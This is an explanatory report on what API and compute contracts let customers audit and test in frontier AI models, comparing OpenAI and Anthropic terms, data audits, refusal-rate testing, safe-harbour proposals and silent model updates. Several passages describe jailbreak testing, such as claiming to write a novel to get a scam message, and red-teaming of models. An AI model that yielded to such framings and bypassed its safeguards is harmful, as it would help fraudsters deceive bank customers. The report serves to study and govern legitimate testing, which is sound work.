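# Contractual rights to audit and test frontier AI models through compute and API agreements

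## What agreements connect compute suppliers, AI developers and API customers?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most organisations that depend on such a model do not hold a copy of it. They send requests over the internet to a model that runs on somebody else's computers, and what they can demand from the supplier depends mostly on a contract. If the model starts to give worse answers, or the supplier withdraws it, the contract largely determines whether the customer may investigate, whether it gets any money back and how long it has to find a replacement.

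The two most important kinds of contract are API agreements and compute agreements. An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which one program calls on another. Under an API agreement, a customer's software sends requests to a hosted model and receives its outputs. Under a compute agreement, the company that trains a model, or some other customer, rents computing capacity. Either may contain an audit right, which is a right to examine the supplier's records, systems or practices, in person or through a third party. A testing right is a right to probe the model's behaviour and to use the results, perhaps by publishing them.

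### One question to a bank's chatbot

Suppose an account holder asks the chatbot on a bank's website why a card payment abroad cost extra. The bank bought the chatbot from a software firm. The firm's servers add instructions and some account data to the question and send it all to the developer, the company that trained the model and decides how to offer it. The model runs on chips that the developer rents from a compute supplier. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) places Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud in this position, between hardware makers and developers. Four contracts connect these parties, one each between the account holder and the bank, the bank and the software firm, the software firm and the developer, and the developer and the compute supplier.

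| Supplier | Customer | Contract between them |
|---|---|---|
| Compute supplier | Developer | Compute agreement |
| Developer | Software firm | API agreement |
| Software firm | Bank | Software subscription or services agreement |
| Bank | Account holder | Terms of use for the bank's website or app |

AI supply chains also include intermediaries that process data, monitor models or fine-tune them (train them further for a particular job), according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025). One company may hold several positions at once. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* notes that OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and the operator of its own chatbot. Some cloud companies train models and sell applications too. Developers and cloud companies are often each other's customers, and sometimes each other's investors.

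The software firm in the bank's story is a reseller, meaning a cloud platform or software firm that sells access to a developer's model under its own contract, and the bank has no direct contract with the developer. It matters who the seller is, and a buyer can easily get this wrong. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models, while Anthropic sells its own, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. A business that uses an Anthropic model there accepts Anthropic's licence terms, so it has contracts with both Anthropic and AWS. Similarly, when US government buyers order through Carahsoft, a technology reseller, Anthropic's terms govern how they use the product.

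### Who can enforce what

A contract normally binds only the parties to it, a rule lawyers call privity. The bank signed with the software firm, so it has no contractual claim on the developer unless someone passes rights down to it. It cannot demand the developer's test records or sue on a promise the developer made to the software firm. Other branches of law, such as negligence, might reach the developer in some cases, but at best they would give the bank damages after a loss and would not let it inspect the model beforehand.

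The rule has exceptions. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 4 Key facts checklist* explains that the English rule, in its strict form, prevented third parties from enforcing a contract even if the signatories meant it to benefit them. Parliament relaxed the rule in 1999. UpCounsel, an online legal-services company, describes a similar exception under which an intended beneficiary may be able to enforce a contract, though someone who merely happens to gain from it ordinarily cannot.

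The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, its standard contract for business customers, avoids that exception by stating that OpenAI and the customer intend no third-party beneficiaries. (A revised version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms.) OpenAI relies on the same exception when it stands to gain. Salesforce, a large software firm, offers its customers OpenAI's *SOC 2 Report*, an auditor's report on OpenAI's security. To open it, a reader must accept confidentiality terms that name OpenAI as an intended beneficiary, entitled to enforce them as if it were a party. So OpenAI can enforce those terms against a bank employee who leaks the report, although under the 2025 agreement the bank could not enforce OpenAI's promises to a software firm.

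Anthropic's Bedrock terms, published by AWS, allow it to suspend a customer's access if one of Anthropic's vendors cuts off something the service needs, and they disclaim liability for the consequences. A dispute between a developer and its supplier could therefore shut down the bank's chatbot, even though the bank has no contract with either company.

### Duties travel down the chain more easily than rights

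Flow-down means passing a duty or a right from one contract in a supply chain into the next. Developers routinely pass down duties. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require API customers to ensure that their end users also follow the API documentation. Anthropic holds both customers and their users to its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with its models. Software firms pass such duties on to their own customers. ServiceNow, which sells workflow software, subjects customers of some of its AI features to Microsoft's terms for Azure AI. The automation company IPsoft asks its customers to follow the rules of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, and acknowledges that these may duplicate its own.

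These duties have consequences even three contracts away. OpenAI's 2025 agreement defined "End User" to include anyone who used a customer's application, which in the example means the bank's account holders. The software firm was responsible for everything those people did through its account, and OpenAI could suspend the firm's access if the firm broke the agreement or if OpenAI had to stop a security emergency. Misuse by a few account holders could therefore have left the rest without the service, even though none of them had signed anything with OpenAI.

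Audit rights take more work to pass down the chain. For the bank to audit the developer this way, the developer must first grant the software firm an audit right that extends to the firm's customers, and the software firm must then write that right into its contract with the bank. If either step is missing, the bank gets no audit right through the chain, though it could approach the developer directly. An article on Mondaq, a site that carries legal commentary, suggests doing so for important deployments of AI agents (systems that take actions such as issuing refunds) and lists audit access among the things to ask for, but notes that a developer may not be willing to negotiate individually. Software firms often say that they too buy on the developer's standard terms and cannot promise customers more than the developer has promised them. This leaves these firms and their customers in dispute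 over who should bear the consequences when a model fails.

### Inspecting, being compensated, leaving

Audit and testing rights help a customer learn about a model and how its developer tested it. A simple clause might let the customer send an independent auditor once a year to inspect the developer's testing records. How much a tester can learn depends on the kind of access. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, such as a question and the model's answer. White-box access opens up the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the values it computes while producing an answer).

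A snapshot is a fixed version of a model with its own identifier. A customer who tests a snapshot can repeat the test on the same version next month, whereas a general product name may refer to a different version by then. Some contracts restrict testing through a competing-use clause, which forbids using a service to build, and sometimes to benchmark, a rival product.

Suppliers commonly share an auditor's report, called an assurance report, with many customers in place of individual inspections. The usual example is a SOC 2 report, which covers a company's controls over security and related matters. Such reports cover a past period. For example, the copy of OpenAI's report that Salesforce posted in November 2025 covered January to June of that year.

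Remedies determine what the customer receives when something goes wrong. The mildest is a service credit, a preset fee reduction for a missed service level. For example, a clause might cut the customer's fee for a month by a tenth if the model is unreachable for more than an hour that month. In OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026), however, a "Service Credit" is a prepaid or promotional balance, not compensation. A liability cap is the most that one party may have to pay the other under the contract. Anthropic's Bedrock terms, as AWS reproduces them, generally set it at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months.

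An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses from specified events, usually claims by third parties. OpenAI indemnifies its API customers against claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, unless, for example, the customer disabled the relevant safety features. Customers also indemnify OpenAI. The 2025 agreement required them to cover OpenAI against third-party claims related to their own applications. If an account holder had sued OpenAI over something the bank's chatbot told him, the software firm, as OpenAI's customer, might have had to cover OpenAI's losses.

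Exit terms govern how either side ends the relationship and what happens in the meantime. For example, the developer might promise to keep a model snapshot running for six months after announcing that the snapshot will be retired, so that the customer can test a replacement. Other exit terms cover notice, refunds of prepaid fees, deletion of data and help with moving the work elsewhere.

The Intellectual Property Owners Association's *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (2026) provides model language for such clauses, written from the buyer's side, with fallback positions for negotiation. Suppliers may still refuse these terms.

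### An audit of what?

A supplier that tells a customer it has passed an audit could mean any of four quite different things.

It could mean how the developer handles customer data: whether it stores the bank's prompts, for how long, who can read them and whether it trains on them. Suppliers usually cover personal data in a separate addendum. OpenAI makes its addendum part of its Services Agreement (OpenAI, 2025). In an older version of that addendum, OpenAI promised to cooperate with customers' audits of its data processing where the law required this. It could offer a summary of a third party's audit instead where the law allowed.

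Assurance reports usually cover security controls, such as rules on who can access which systems and procedures for responding to an intrusion. Under the 2025 agreement, a customer could ask OpenAI once a year for its latest audit reports, which the company described as covering its "security policies, procedures, and controls". Anthropic offers SOC 2 Type II reports through an online compliance centre. "Type II" means that the auditor checked both that the controls existed and whether they worked over a period of time.

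An audit of model behaviour tests how the model responds to requests, including whether its answers are accurate, whether it treats similar customers alike and whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in documents. National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) recommends that customers seek commitments on accuracy, bias testing and documented limitations, tied to benchmarks where possible, but warns that the opacity of AI models may make accuracy or bias impossible to verify. The bank faces a further complication because its chatbot combines the model with the software firm's instructions, data and filters, and a wrong answer may come from any of them. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider* (2026) argues for audits of whole deployed systems, to complement evaluations of the model alone, because the effects of one component can cascade through the others.

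The developer's safety practices include how it looks for dangerous capabilities before a release, who can delay a launch, how staff record incidents, and whether managers follow its published safety policy. An auditor would need documents and interviews to assess these practices, because questioning the model can't show, for example, whether anybody read the test results before launch.

Good results on one of these are weak evidence about the others. A developer may delete every prompt on schedule and have a clean SOC 2 report, then release an update that makes the chatbot misquote the bank's fees. A customer who asks for "audit rights" without specifying what to audit may well receive a security report and realize only after the first failure that it wanted something else audited.

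### What published safety reports leave out

Developers already publish safety reports on new models, often called system cards. These reports are free, and they cover hazards, such as help with building weapons, that a bank has neither the skill nor a good reason to test for, so it is reasonable to ask why a customer should bargain for more.

Models change after their launch reports come out. *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) observes that when a supplier updates a model or its controls, a product built on it can behave differently even though the product's maker has shipped no new code, and that the facts needed to explain the change may be split between the two companies. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) warns that where companies in a chain communicate badly, a flaw in one model update can spread to many products further down. A launch report cannot explain what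 an update did to a bank's chatbot months later, but the bank might find out if its contract requires the supplier to give notice of changes and answer questions about them.

A safety report is largely the developer's own account of its work, and the developer chooses what to include. An audit right lets someone else check that account. Many customers would rarely use the right, because audits cost money and take expertise. But a developer has some extra reason to keep its records in order if it knows a customer may inspect them.

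It is unclear whether a published safety report contractually binds the developer. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI warranted that its services would conform in all material respects to their documentation, which it defined to include any documentation it made publicly available. A customer could argue that this definition covers a safety report. OpenAI could reply that a report of test results describes a model without guaranteeing anything about it, and that the agreement expressly replaced all earlier communications between the parties. A customer that intends to rely on a safety report would be better protected if the contract named the report and stated what happens if the model no longer matches it.

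## What do standard API terms let a customer inspect and test?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms let a customer check a model's answers but give no right to examine how the developer trained the model or tested it before release. Both companies grant an audit right in a separate data protection document, but it covers only how they handle and protect customers' data. It is less clear whether a customer may deliberately try to make the model misbehave, as safety testers often do, and OpenAI's 2025 terms often do not allow it.

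### The terms side by side

The main contracts are OpenAI's *Services Agreement* and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. Anthropic's terms are dated 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas. An earlier version of OpenAI's agreement took effect on 31 May 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, a post on the company's developer forum. The revised version replaced it on 1 January 2026.

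The older version still matters because OpenAI promised in it that later changes, except those needed to comply with the law, would not apply to order forms that both sides had already signed. An order form lists what the customer is buying and for how long. A software firm that signed a three-year order form in June 2025 may therefore remain on the May 2025 terms until 2028. Newer rules would apply only to services or features launched after it signed, though a new model might well count as one. A customer who only accepted the terms on OpenAI's website has no such protection. Anthropic can change its standard terms by posting the new text 30 days in advance.

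The audit rights are in two further documents. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026, and Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) since 24 February 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main terms | Services Agreement, May 2025 version | Commercial Terms, June 2025 |
| Audit right | Handling of personal data | Controls and compliance under the data addendum |
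| Assurance reports | Latest reports, once a year, on written request | Reports or certificates on written request, plus a summary of the latest penetration test |
| Competing use | No using outputs to develop competing AI models, with narrow exceptions | No using the service to build a competing product or service |
| Benchmarking | No express rule | No express rule |
| Bypassing safeguards | Forbidden | No separate ban in the main terms, but the Usage Policy also applies |
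| Security or safety research | No exception to the restrictions | No exception to the restrictions |
| Publishing test results | No express right; no public statements about the relationship without permission | No express right and no express ban |
| Grounds for suspension | Legal requirement, breach of the agreement or policies, security emergency | Reasonable belief that there is a breach, a security risk, illegality or a material rise in costs; loss of a vendor |

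Anthropic hires outside assessors every year to run a penetration test, in which they try to break into the company's systems. They look for ways to reach customer data, so a bank learns very little from the test about whether the model gives good answers.

A customer who buys a model through Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud or Amazon Bedrock also has to read that platform's contract, which may allow or forbid different things.

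Anthropic makes customers responsible for evaluating whether outputs suit their intended use, with human review where appropriate. OpenAI makes customers "solely responsible" for evaluating the accuracy and appropriateness of outputs. Either company would therefore find it hard to argue that an ordinary accuracy test breaches the contract.

But these clauses do not require the developer to do anything. If the bank's chatbot starts to misquote fees, the software firm that built it can measure how often this happens, though it cannot make the developer explain the change or hand over the tests the developer ran before the update.

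OpenAI promises to email customers when an update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to give notice and leave. ConductAtlas quotes the same limit from the January 2026 version. Five days is not long to find out whether an update has damaged a banking chatbot, unless the firm already has test questions and a record of the previous version's answers. OpenAI also decides, at least initially, whether a reduction is material enough to announce.

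### How a data audit works

Suppose the software firm wants to check whether OpenAI deletes the messages of the bank's account holders when it should. The firm starts with a reasonable written request. OpenAI has to help only as far as data-protection law requires. Once a year, OpenAI will send its privacy and security policies and other information needed to show that it complies with the addendum.

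If the firm still wants an inspection, it must sign a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI and pay all the costs. It may inspect no more than once a year, with as little disruption as possible, and only where an inspection is necessary to confirm that OpenAI processes the data as promised. OpenAI can still substitute a summary of its auditors' reports where the law allows, so a firm that requests an inspection may well receive only a summary. Anything the firm learns is OpenAI's confidential information.

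OpenAI's *ChatGPT Sites Data Processing Addendum*, which covers a tool for building websites, states this order more openly. The customer first receives a summary of the audit reports, for which OpenAI may charge a nominal fee. The customer may ask for more information or an inspection by a qualified auditor only if the summary is not enough to show the customer's own compliance with the law, and OpenAI promises to "reasonably consider" the request.

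Anthropic's clause is more generous on paper. The customer can have the existing reports and also carry out an audit, because Anthropic has not reserved a right to substitute the reports for an audit. The customer does not have to show that the law entitles it to an audit, and it can send its own staff or an outside auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. But the two sides must first agree on the start date, scope, duration and security arrangements, and a supplier could delay the audit by taking a long time to agree.

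Anthropic also limits audits to one every twelve months, unless there are signs of non-compliance or a regulator requires another. The customer pays its own costs, and also pays Anthropic's reasonable costs unless data-protection law requires the audit or the customer is responding to a security breach. The customer may use the results only to meet its own regulatory audit requirements or to confirm that Anthropic is complying with the addendum, so it could not publish them as a review of Anthropic's security.

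Suppliers offer these clauses largely because the law requires them to. Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a company that processes personal data for somebody else to allow audits and contribute to them. No comparable general rule requires a developer to let every business customer audit how its model behaves, and neither company's standard terms include a right to do so.

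The two addenda differ slightly in the data they protect. OpenAI defines "Customer Data" as personal data that it processes for the customer. Anthropic's definition covers everything the customer submits, and its promises on security and deletion apply to all of it. An Anthropic customer could therefore audit how the company protects a confidential pricing formula that contains no personal data, though this would still be an audit of data handling.

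A misquoted fee therefore falls outside both addenda. But if the chatbot told one account holder another's balance, that output would be evidence of a possible data breach, and an auditor could reasonably ask how the information got there. Even then, the auditor would be investigating a leak, and neither addendum would entitle them to the developer's general test results.

The bank can't request an audit itself, but OpenAI allows audits "by, or on behalf of" its customer. The software firm could appoint the bank's auditor as its own, if OpenAI signs a confidentiality agreement that lets the bank see the findings. The bank should agree this with the firm before it buys the chatbot, since the firm has little reason to pay for an audit afterwards.

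### Comparing two models before buying

Now suppose the software firm has not yet chosen a model and wants to compare the refusal rates of two, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. A refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines to answer. The firm writes 400 legitimate questions, including some that sound suspicious, such as how to take money out of a joint account without the other holder's signature. It adds 100 requests the chatbot ought to refuse, such as one for a text message that impersonates the bank's fraud team. It sends all 500 to both models and counts the refusals.

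The 400 legitimate questions raise no difficulty, because the firm is using the service as any customer would and evaluating the outputs, as both contracts require.

The number of requests might cause a problem. Models can give different answers to the same question, so the firm may want to ask each question 20 times, which makes 10,000 requests per model. OpenAI's rate limits restrict how many requests an account can send in a given time, and customers are forbidden to circumvent them. The firm can run the test slowly or ask for a higher limit, but it can't get around the limit by spreading the requests over several accounts.

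It is less clear whether the terms allow the 100 improper requests. Both developers require customers to follow their usage policies, and neither main contract makes an exception for testers who hope the model will refuse. The firm can argue that it is not using the model for fraud, since nobody will receive the text message. That seems to me the better reading, but the developer cannot tell a tester from a fraudster by the request alone. OpenAI deletes a customer's data within 30 days after the contract ends, but it may keep inputs and outputs that break its restrictions.

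The firm also needs to check the policy in force on the day of the test. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic has restructured its Usage Policy, effective 12 November 2026, and that the new version sorts requirements into three categories, including universal standards and high-risk uses.

A realistic test would go further, because people who want a scam message from a chatbot don't stop at the first refusal. They claim to be writing a novel, or to be training bank staff to recognize fraud. Testers call a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards a jailbreak. OpenAI's 2025 agreement forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", with no exception for research or for a customer testing its own product. The firm might struggle to argue that it was attacking only its own filters and instructions, because the same prompt also goes through OpenAI's model, and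 if it works it has probably defeated OpenAI's safeguards as well as the firm's.

The firm therefore needs OpenAI's permission to test its own chatbot against the methods fraudsters will use. This restriction is fairly recent. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which preceded the Services Agreement, banned reverse engineering and model extraction but did not list bypassing safety measures among the restrictions, although customers also had to follow OpenAI's separate policies then.

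Reverse engineering means studying a product from the outside to work out how it functions. OpenAI defines it to include any attempt to discover the "underlying components" of its services, except where the law protects such attempts. Counting refusals shouldn't qualify, but a customer might be reverse engineering if they send thousands of slightly different prompts to find exactly where a hidden filter blocks a request. Anthropic forbids reverse engineering without defining it.

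If the firm hires a specialist to run the test, it may not give him its API key, the code that identifies its account. OpenAI bans customers from buying, selling or transferring keys, and users from sharing login details with each other. But consultants may count as the customer's end users, so the firm can give the specialist his own login, and is then responsible for what he does with it.

OpenAI comes closest to inviting tests in its rules on previews and other beta services, which it offers "to allow testing and evaluation" under its Service terms. Tests of these services are a poor basis for a purchase because OpenAI gives no warranties on them, excludes them from its indemnities and, under the 2025 agreement, could change them at any time without notice. A refusal rate measured on a preview may not hold for the product the firm eventually buys.

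The firm can do most things with the results internally. It might train a small classifier, a model that sorts requests into categories, to send suspicious questions to a human. OpenAI lets customers train classifiers on its outputs as long as they don't distribute or sell them. If the firm sold the classifier to banks as part of its chatbot, it could lose that exception and would have to show that the classifier doesn't compete with OpenAI. Anthropic lists no exception for classifiers, but it forbids training on its service only if the result competes with Anthropic. A filter for banking questions probably doesn't.

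Publishing the results is riskier with OpenAI than with Anthropic. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the customer owns the outputs, but neither side may make a public statement about their relationship without written permission. A customer could publish a table of refusal rates without mentioning the relationship, but a blog post titled "Why we chose Anthropic over OpenAI for our bank chatbot" is much more likely to need permission. Customers must also follow OpenAI's separate Sharing and Publication Policy. Anthropic treats inputs and outputs as the customer's confidential information, which the customer is free to disclose, and its main terms do not restrict what customers say about the service.

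### What suspension would mean for a tester

A developer that objects to a test can suspend the customer's account without suing. OpenAI has made this easier over time. Its old Business Terms let it suspend a customer for repeated or material breaches of its policies, or for security risks and other credible threats of harm. The 2025 agreement no longer required a breach to be repeated or material, so a single minor one could be enough. OpenAI promised reasonable efforts to warn the customer first, but could skip the warning where necessary. ConductAtlas lists much the same grounds for the January 2026 version, in a model-generated summary that no person checked.

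Anthropic can suspend a customer when it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users is breaking the rules, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. If an automated system flagged 100 requests for scam messages in an afternoon, Anthropic would have a decent argument that its belief was reasonable.

The suspended firm may have to wait for a remedy. Anthropic's terms provide for up to 45 days of informal discussion before either side can begin arbitration, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement provides for 60. Anthropic's terms allow the firm to go to court sooner for an order restoring access. OpenAI's agreement allows requests for court orders outside arbitration only over abuse of the services or infringement of intellectual property, which will usually help OpenAI rather than its customer.

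A firm that tests from the account behind its live chatbot takes a serious risk, because a suspension would shut down the chatbot as well as the test. A separate account reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since both companies may suspend a customer's access to all their services. OpenAI usually excludes liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, but not when a customer breaches the restrictions on use, so a firm that jailbreaks the model without permission may owe more than it would for an ordinary breach.

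### When the tester is a competitor

Some software companies, most famously Oracle in its database licences, forbid customers to benchmark their products or to publish the results. OpenAI and Anthropic do neither in their main terms. They restrict what a customer may build, so a benchmark conflicts with those terms only if it helps to build something that competes with the provider.

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict competing uses differently. OpenAI forbids customers to use outputs to develop competing AI models. A copy of its agreement for US government buyers, hosted by the reseller Carahsoft, contains the same ban, so it applies to public agencies by default. Anthropic forbids customers to access its service to build any competing "product or service", which includes training a competing model. A software firm that sells a chatbot built on Anthropic's model, Claude, probably does not breach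 this ban, even though Anthropic has its own chatbot, because Anthropic expressly permits customers to power their products with its models. But what counts as competing could change as Anthropic launches its own products for particular industries.

Anthropic used this clause against OpenAI in the summer of 2025. Wired's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* reported that August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's API access. According to Wired's sources, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with its own models on coding, creative writing and responses to safety-related prompts. Anthropic's spokesperson emphasized instead that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, and said that this directly violated the terms.

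OpenAI answered that evaluating other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was standard in the industry. It said it respected the decision but found it disappointing, since Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's API. Anthropic then said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

Both accounts could be true. An engineer can use the same access to measure a rival's model and to help write his own company's product. Even measurement alone can help a competitor, because a developer can use the results to find where its own model is weaker and improve it. No court or arbitrator ruled on the matter, so the scope of the clause is still unclear.

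The episode is mildly reassuring for ordinary customers, because if Anthropic accepts benchmarking by its closest rival, it is unlikely to object when a software firm compares two models before buying one. But the firm cannot rely on a spokesperson's remark as a contract term, because Anthropic's commercial terms change only through its own updates or a document that both sides have signed.

Anthropic's customers must cooperate with its reasonable requests for information about who they are and how they use the service, but they have no matching right to ask how Anthropic tested the model. If Anthropic prefers not to supply a particular tester, it can end the contract on 30 days' notice without alleging any breach.

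### Suppliers' reasons, and a proposed safe harbour

Developers have some good reasons to limit testing, including to prevent rivals from copying their models. A rival can send a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. This gives the rival some of the benefit of the original training without paying for it. A large evaluation can look much like the early stages of distillation in the developer's logs, because both consist of many varied questions sent by a program. The risk of distillation justifies limits on volume and on training with the outputs, but it does little to justify stopping a firm that sends 500 questions and tallies the results.

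The risk of abuse is a stronger reason for restricting jailbreaks. A prompt that works for a tester also works for a fraudster, and anyone can copy it if the tester publishes it. If a developer exempted everyone who claimed to be testing, abusers would make the same claim. However, the developer could ask testers to identify themselves beforehand and report their findings privately.

An auditor with broad access to the developer's premises or systems might see other customers' confidential information. Anthropic keeps customers' data "logically separated", which suggests that software controls, and not necessarily separate machines, keep one customer's data from another. The risk of exposure is a fair reason to limit who inspects and what they see, but it doesn't apply to black-box tests.

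*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that developers' terms and enforcement discourage good-faith safety research, because researchers fear losing their accounts or being sued. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The paper asks developers to commit to a legal safe harbour, under which they would not take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow reasonable rules on disclosing what they find. It also asks for a technical safe harbour, which would protect these researchers' accounts from suspension.

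The second promise is harder to keep because the developer has to know whom to protect. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could help vet researchers, or that developers could offer a transparent appeal to people whose accounts they had closed. They argued that developers' own researcher access programmes were not an adequate substitute, partly because the developer chooses who is admitted.

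*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a second paper by Longpre and colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting the flaws testers find, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection for those who use them, and a shared system for sending reports to every affected company. The shared system matters because a jailbreak that works on one developer's model often works on others, so a tester who tells only one developer leaves the rest exposed.

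Neither OpenAI's 2025 agreement nor Anthropic's commercial terms contain a safe harbour of this kind. A developer can make such a promise elsewhere, such as in the rules of a bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting security flaws. A tester has reason to check the scope of those rules, because a promise that covers attempts to break into a developer's servers does not necessarily cover attempts to make its model write a scam message. A developer that promises not to sue can also still close the tester's account.

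A software firm preparing to sell a chatbot to banks may not qualify as a public-interest researcher, so it would do better to ask the developer for its own written permission to test. A useful permission would name the testers, the account, the model snapshot and the dates. It would also allow prompts that the usage policy otherwise forbids and require the developer to call a named person before suspending access. In return, the developer could ask the firm to show it any successful jailbreak and give it, say, 60 days to fix the problem before telling anyone else.

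Where the firm records this permission also affects whether it prevails over conflicting terms. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the order form prevails over every other document, including the usage policies, so the order form is the natural place for the permission. However, OpenAI's current Service terms override the customer's "Agreement" in a conflict, and it is unclear whether "Agreement" includes the order form. With Anthropic, both sides would have to sign the permission, and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* take priority over the commercial terms for the services they cover. With either developer, the permission should state expressly that it prevails over the developer's other terms and policies.

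## What can a customer learn by testing, and what access must the contract grant?

A customer who can only send questions and read the answers can still estimate how often a model fails, compare how it treats different groups of people and notice many changes to it. Such black-box tests can't show whether the model behind the API is the one the developer evaluated before release, and they often fail to detect a supplier who swaps models only some of the time. A contract can fill some of these gaps, mostly with terms the developer could easily meet.

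### How many questions are enough?

Suppose the software firm asks its chatbot 3,000 questions about the bank's fees, drawn at random from the kind that account holders ask, and every answer is correct. The failure rate may still be above zero. If the model misquotes a fee with probability p each time, the chance of 3,000 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^3000. The firm looks for the value of p at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

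(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives 3,000 × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The firm can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works for any large number of tests without a failure, so 300 clean tests give a bound of 1% and 30,000 give 0.01%.

Even a 0.1% failure rate may be too high for a bank. If account holders ask a million fee questions a year, they could get 1,000 wrong answers. A single failure among the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

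More tests are needed to notice that an update has made the model slightly worse. Suppose the old version answers 90% of a harder set of questions correctly, and the firm wants to know if the new one manages only 85%. It tests n questions on each version. The difference between the two success rates will vary by chance, with a standard error of √[(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15)/n], or √(0.2175/n). At the usual 5% significance level, the firm treats a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold (statisticians call this chance the power of the test), the true difference must be a further 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 in total. The firm therefore needs

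0.05 = 2.8 × √(0.2175/n), so n = 2.8² × 0.2175 / 0.05² ≈ 680.

Smaller changes take many more questions to detect. Detecting a fall from 90% to 89% takes about 14,700 questions on each version. The firm can save some work by asking both versions the same questions and looking only at those where the results differ. If 7% of questions go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right, a net fall of five percentage points, about 280 questions are enough.

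Repeating a question adds less information than asking a new one, because the model tends to get the same question right or wrong each time. If the firm asks 500 questions 20 times each, and the correlation between repeated answers to the same question is 0.5, the 10,000 answers provide only about as much information as 950 independent ones.

For questions with very short answers, log probabilities can remove the need to ask the same question repeatedly. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability before it picks one. Some APIs report the logarithms of these probabilities. If the right answer is "yes", the firm can read from one response how likely the model was to give it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists log probabilities among what evaluators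 need, because they reduce random variation in the results and therefore the cost of a test. The firm still needs to ask as wide a range of questions as it would without them.

These figures hold only if the tests resemble real use. If the firm writes its questions in tidy English and account holders type fragments in three languages, the 0.1% bound applies only to questions in tidy English. The bound also doesn't cover fraudsters, who search for questions that make the model fail rather than asking at random.

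The figures also hold only if the model stays the same. If the developer replaces the model after the test, the firm has measured a model its customers no longer use. A customer therefore needs a contractual right to keep calling one named snapshot, an arrangement usually known as version pinning.

### Matching a model to its safety report

A customer who pins a snapshot still relies on the developer to serve it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined how much outsiders could check at nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, which run models for customers (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate). They define a silent update as a change that the supplier does not disclose and that materially affects how a system behaves. The supplier might have retrained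 the model or changed a safety filter, the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) or the rules that determine which model handles a request.

The scorecard had 29 questions, such as whether customers can pin an exact version and whether the changelog describes changes in behaviour as well as new launches. Four further questions applied only to hosts. One rater scored all the companies from public documents and ordinary API access, and linked each score to a passage of evidence. Where documents had changed or were incomplete, the rater looked at archived copies from up to a year earlier. If every developer scored zero on a question, the rater searched for counterexamples before accepting the result. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not rescore the companies, so nobody knows how closely a second rater would have agreed.

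Developers scored an average of 16.4 out of 37 points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8, though Meta's API was partly closed to outsiders during the study.

| What an outsider could find | Developers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| Terms that permit benchmarking by third parties | 3 |
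| A public list of the snapshots that general names point to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to link an API response to a published evaluation | 0 |
| A usage policy tied to a particular version | 0 |

An outsider would need two things to link a response to an evaluation: a safety report that names the snapshot tested and a way to confirm that the API is serving it. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but API customers call snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't specify which snapshot produced which result. Anthropic came closest to meeting this standard. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, although some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions. Customers must still rely on Anthropic's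 assurance that the API serves that snapshot.

General product names are a worse basis for testing. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Eight of the nine developers publish a changelog, but only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) describe how a version's behaviour has changed.

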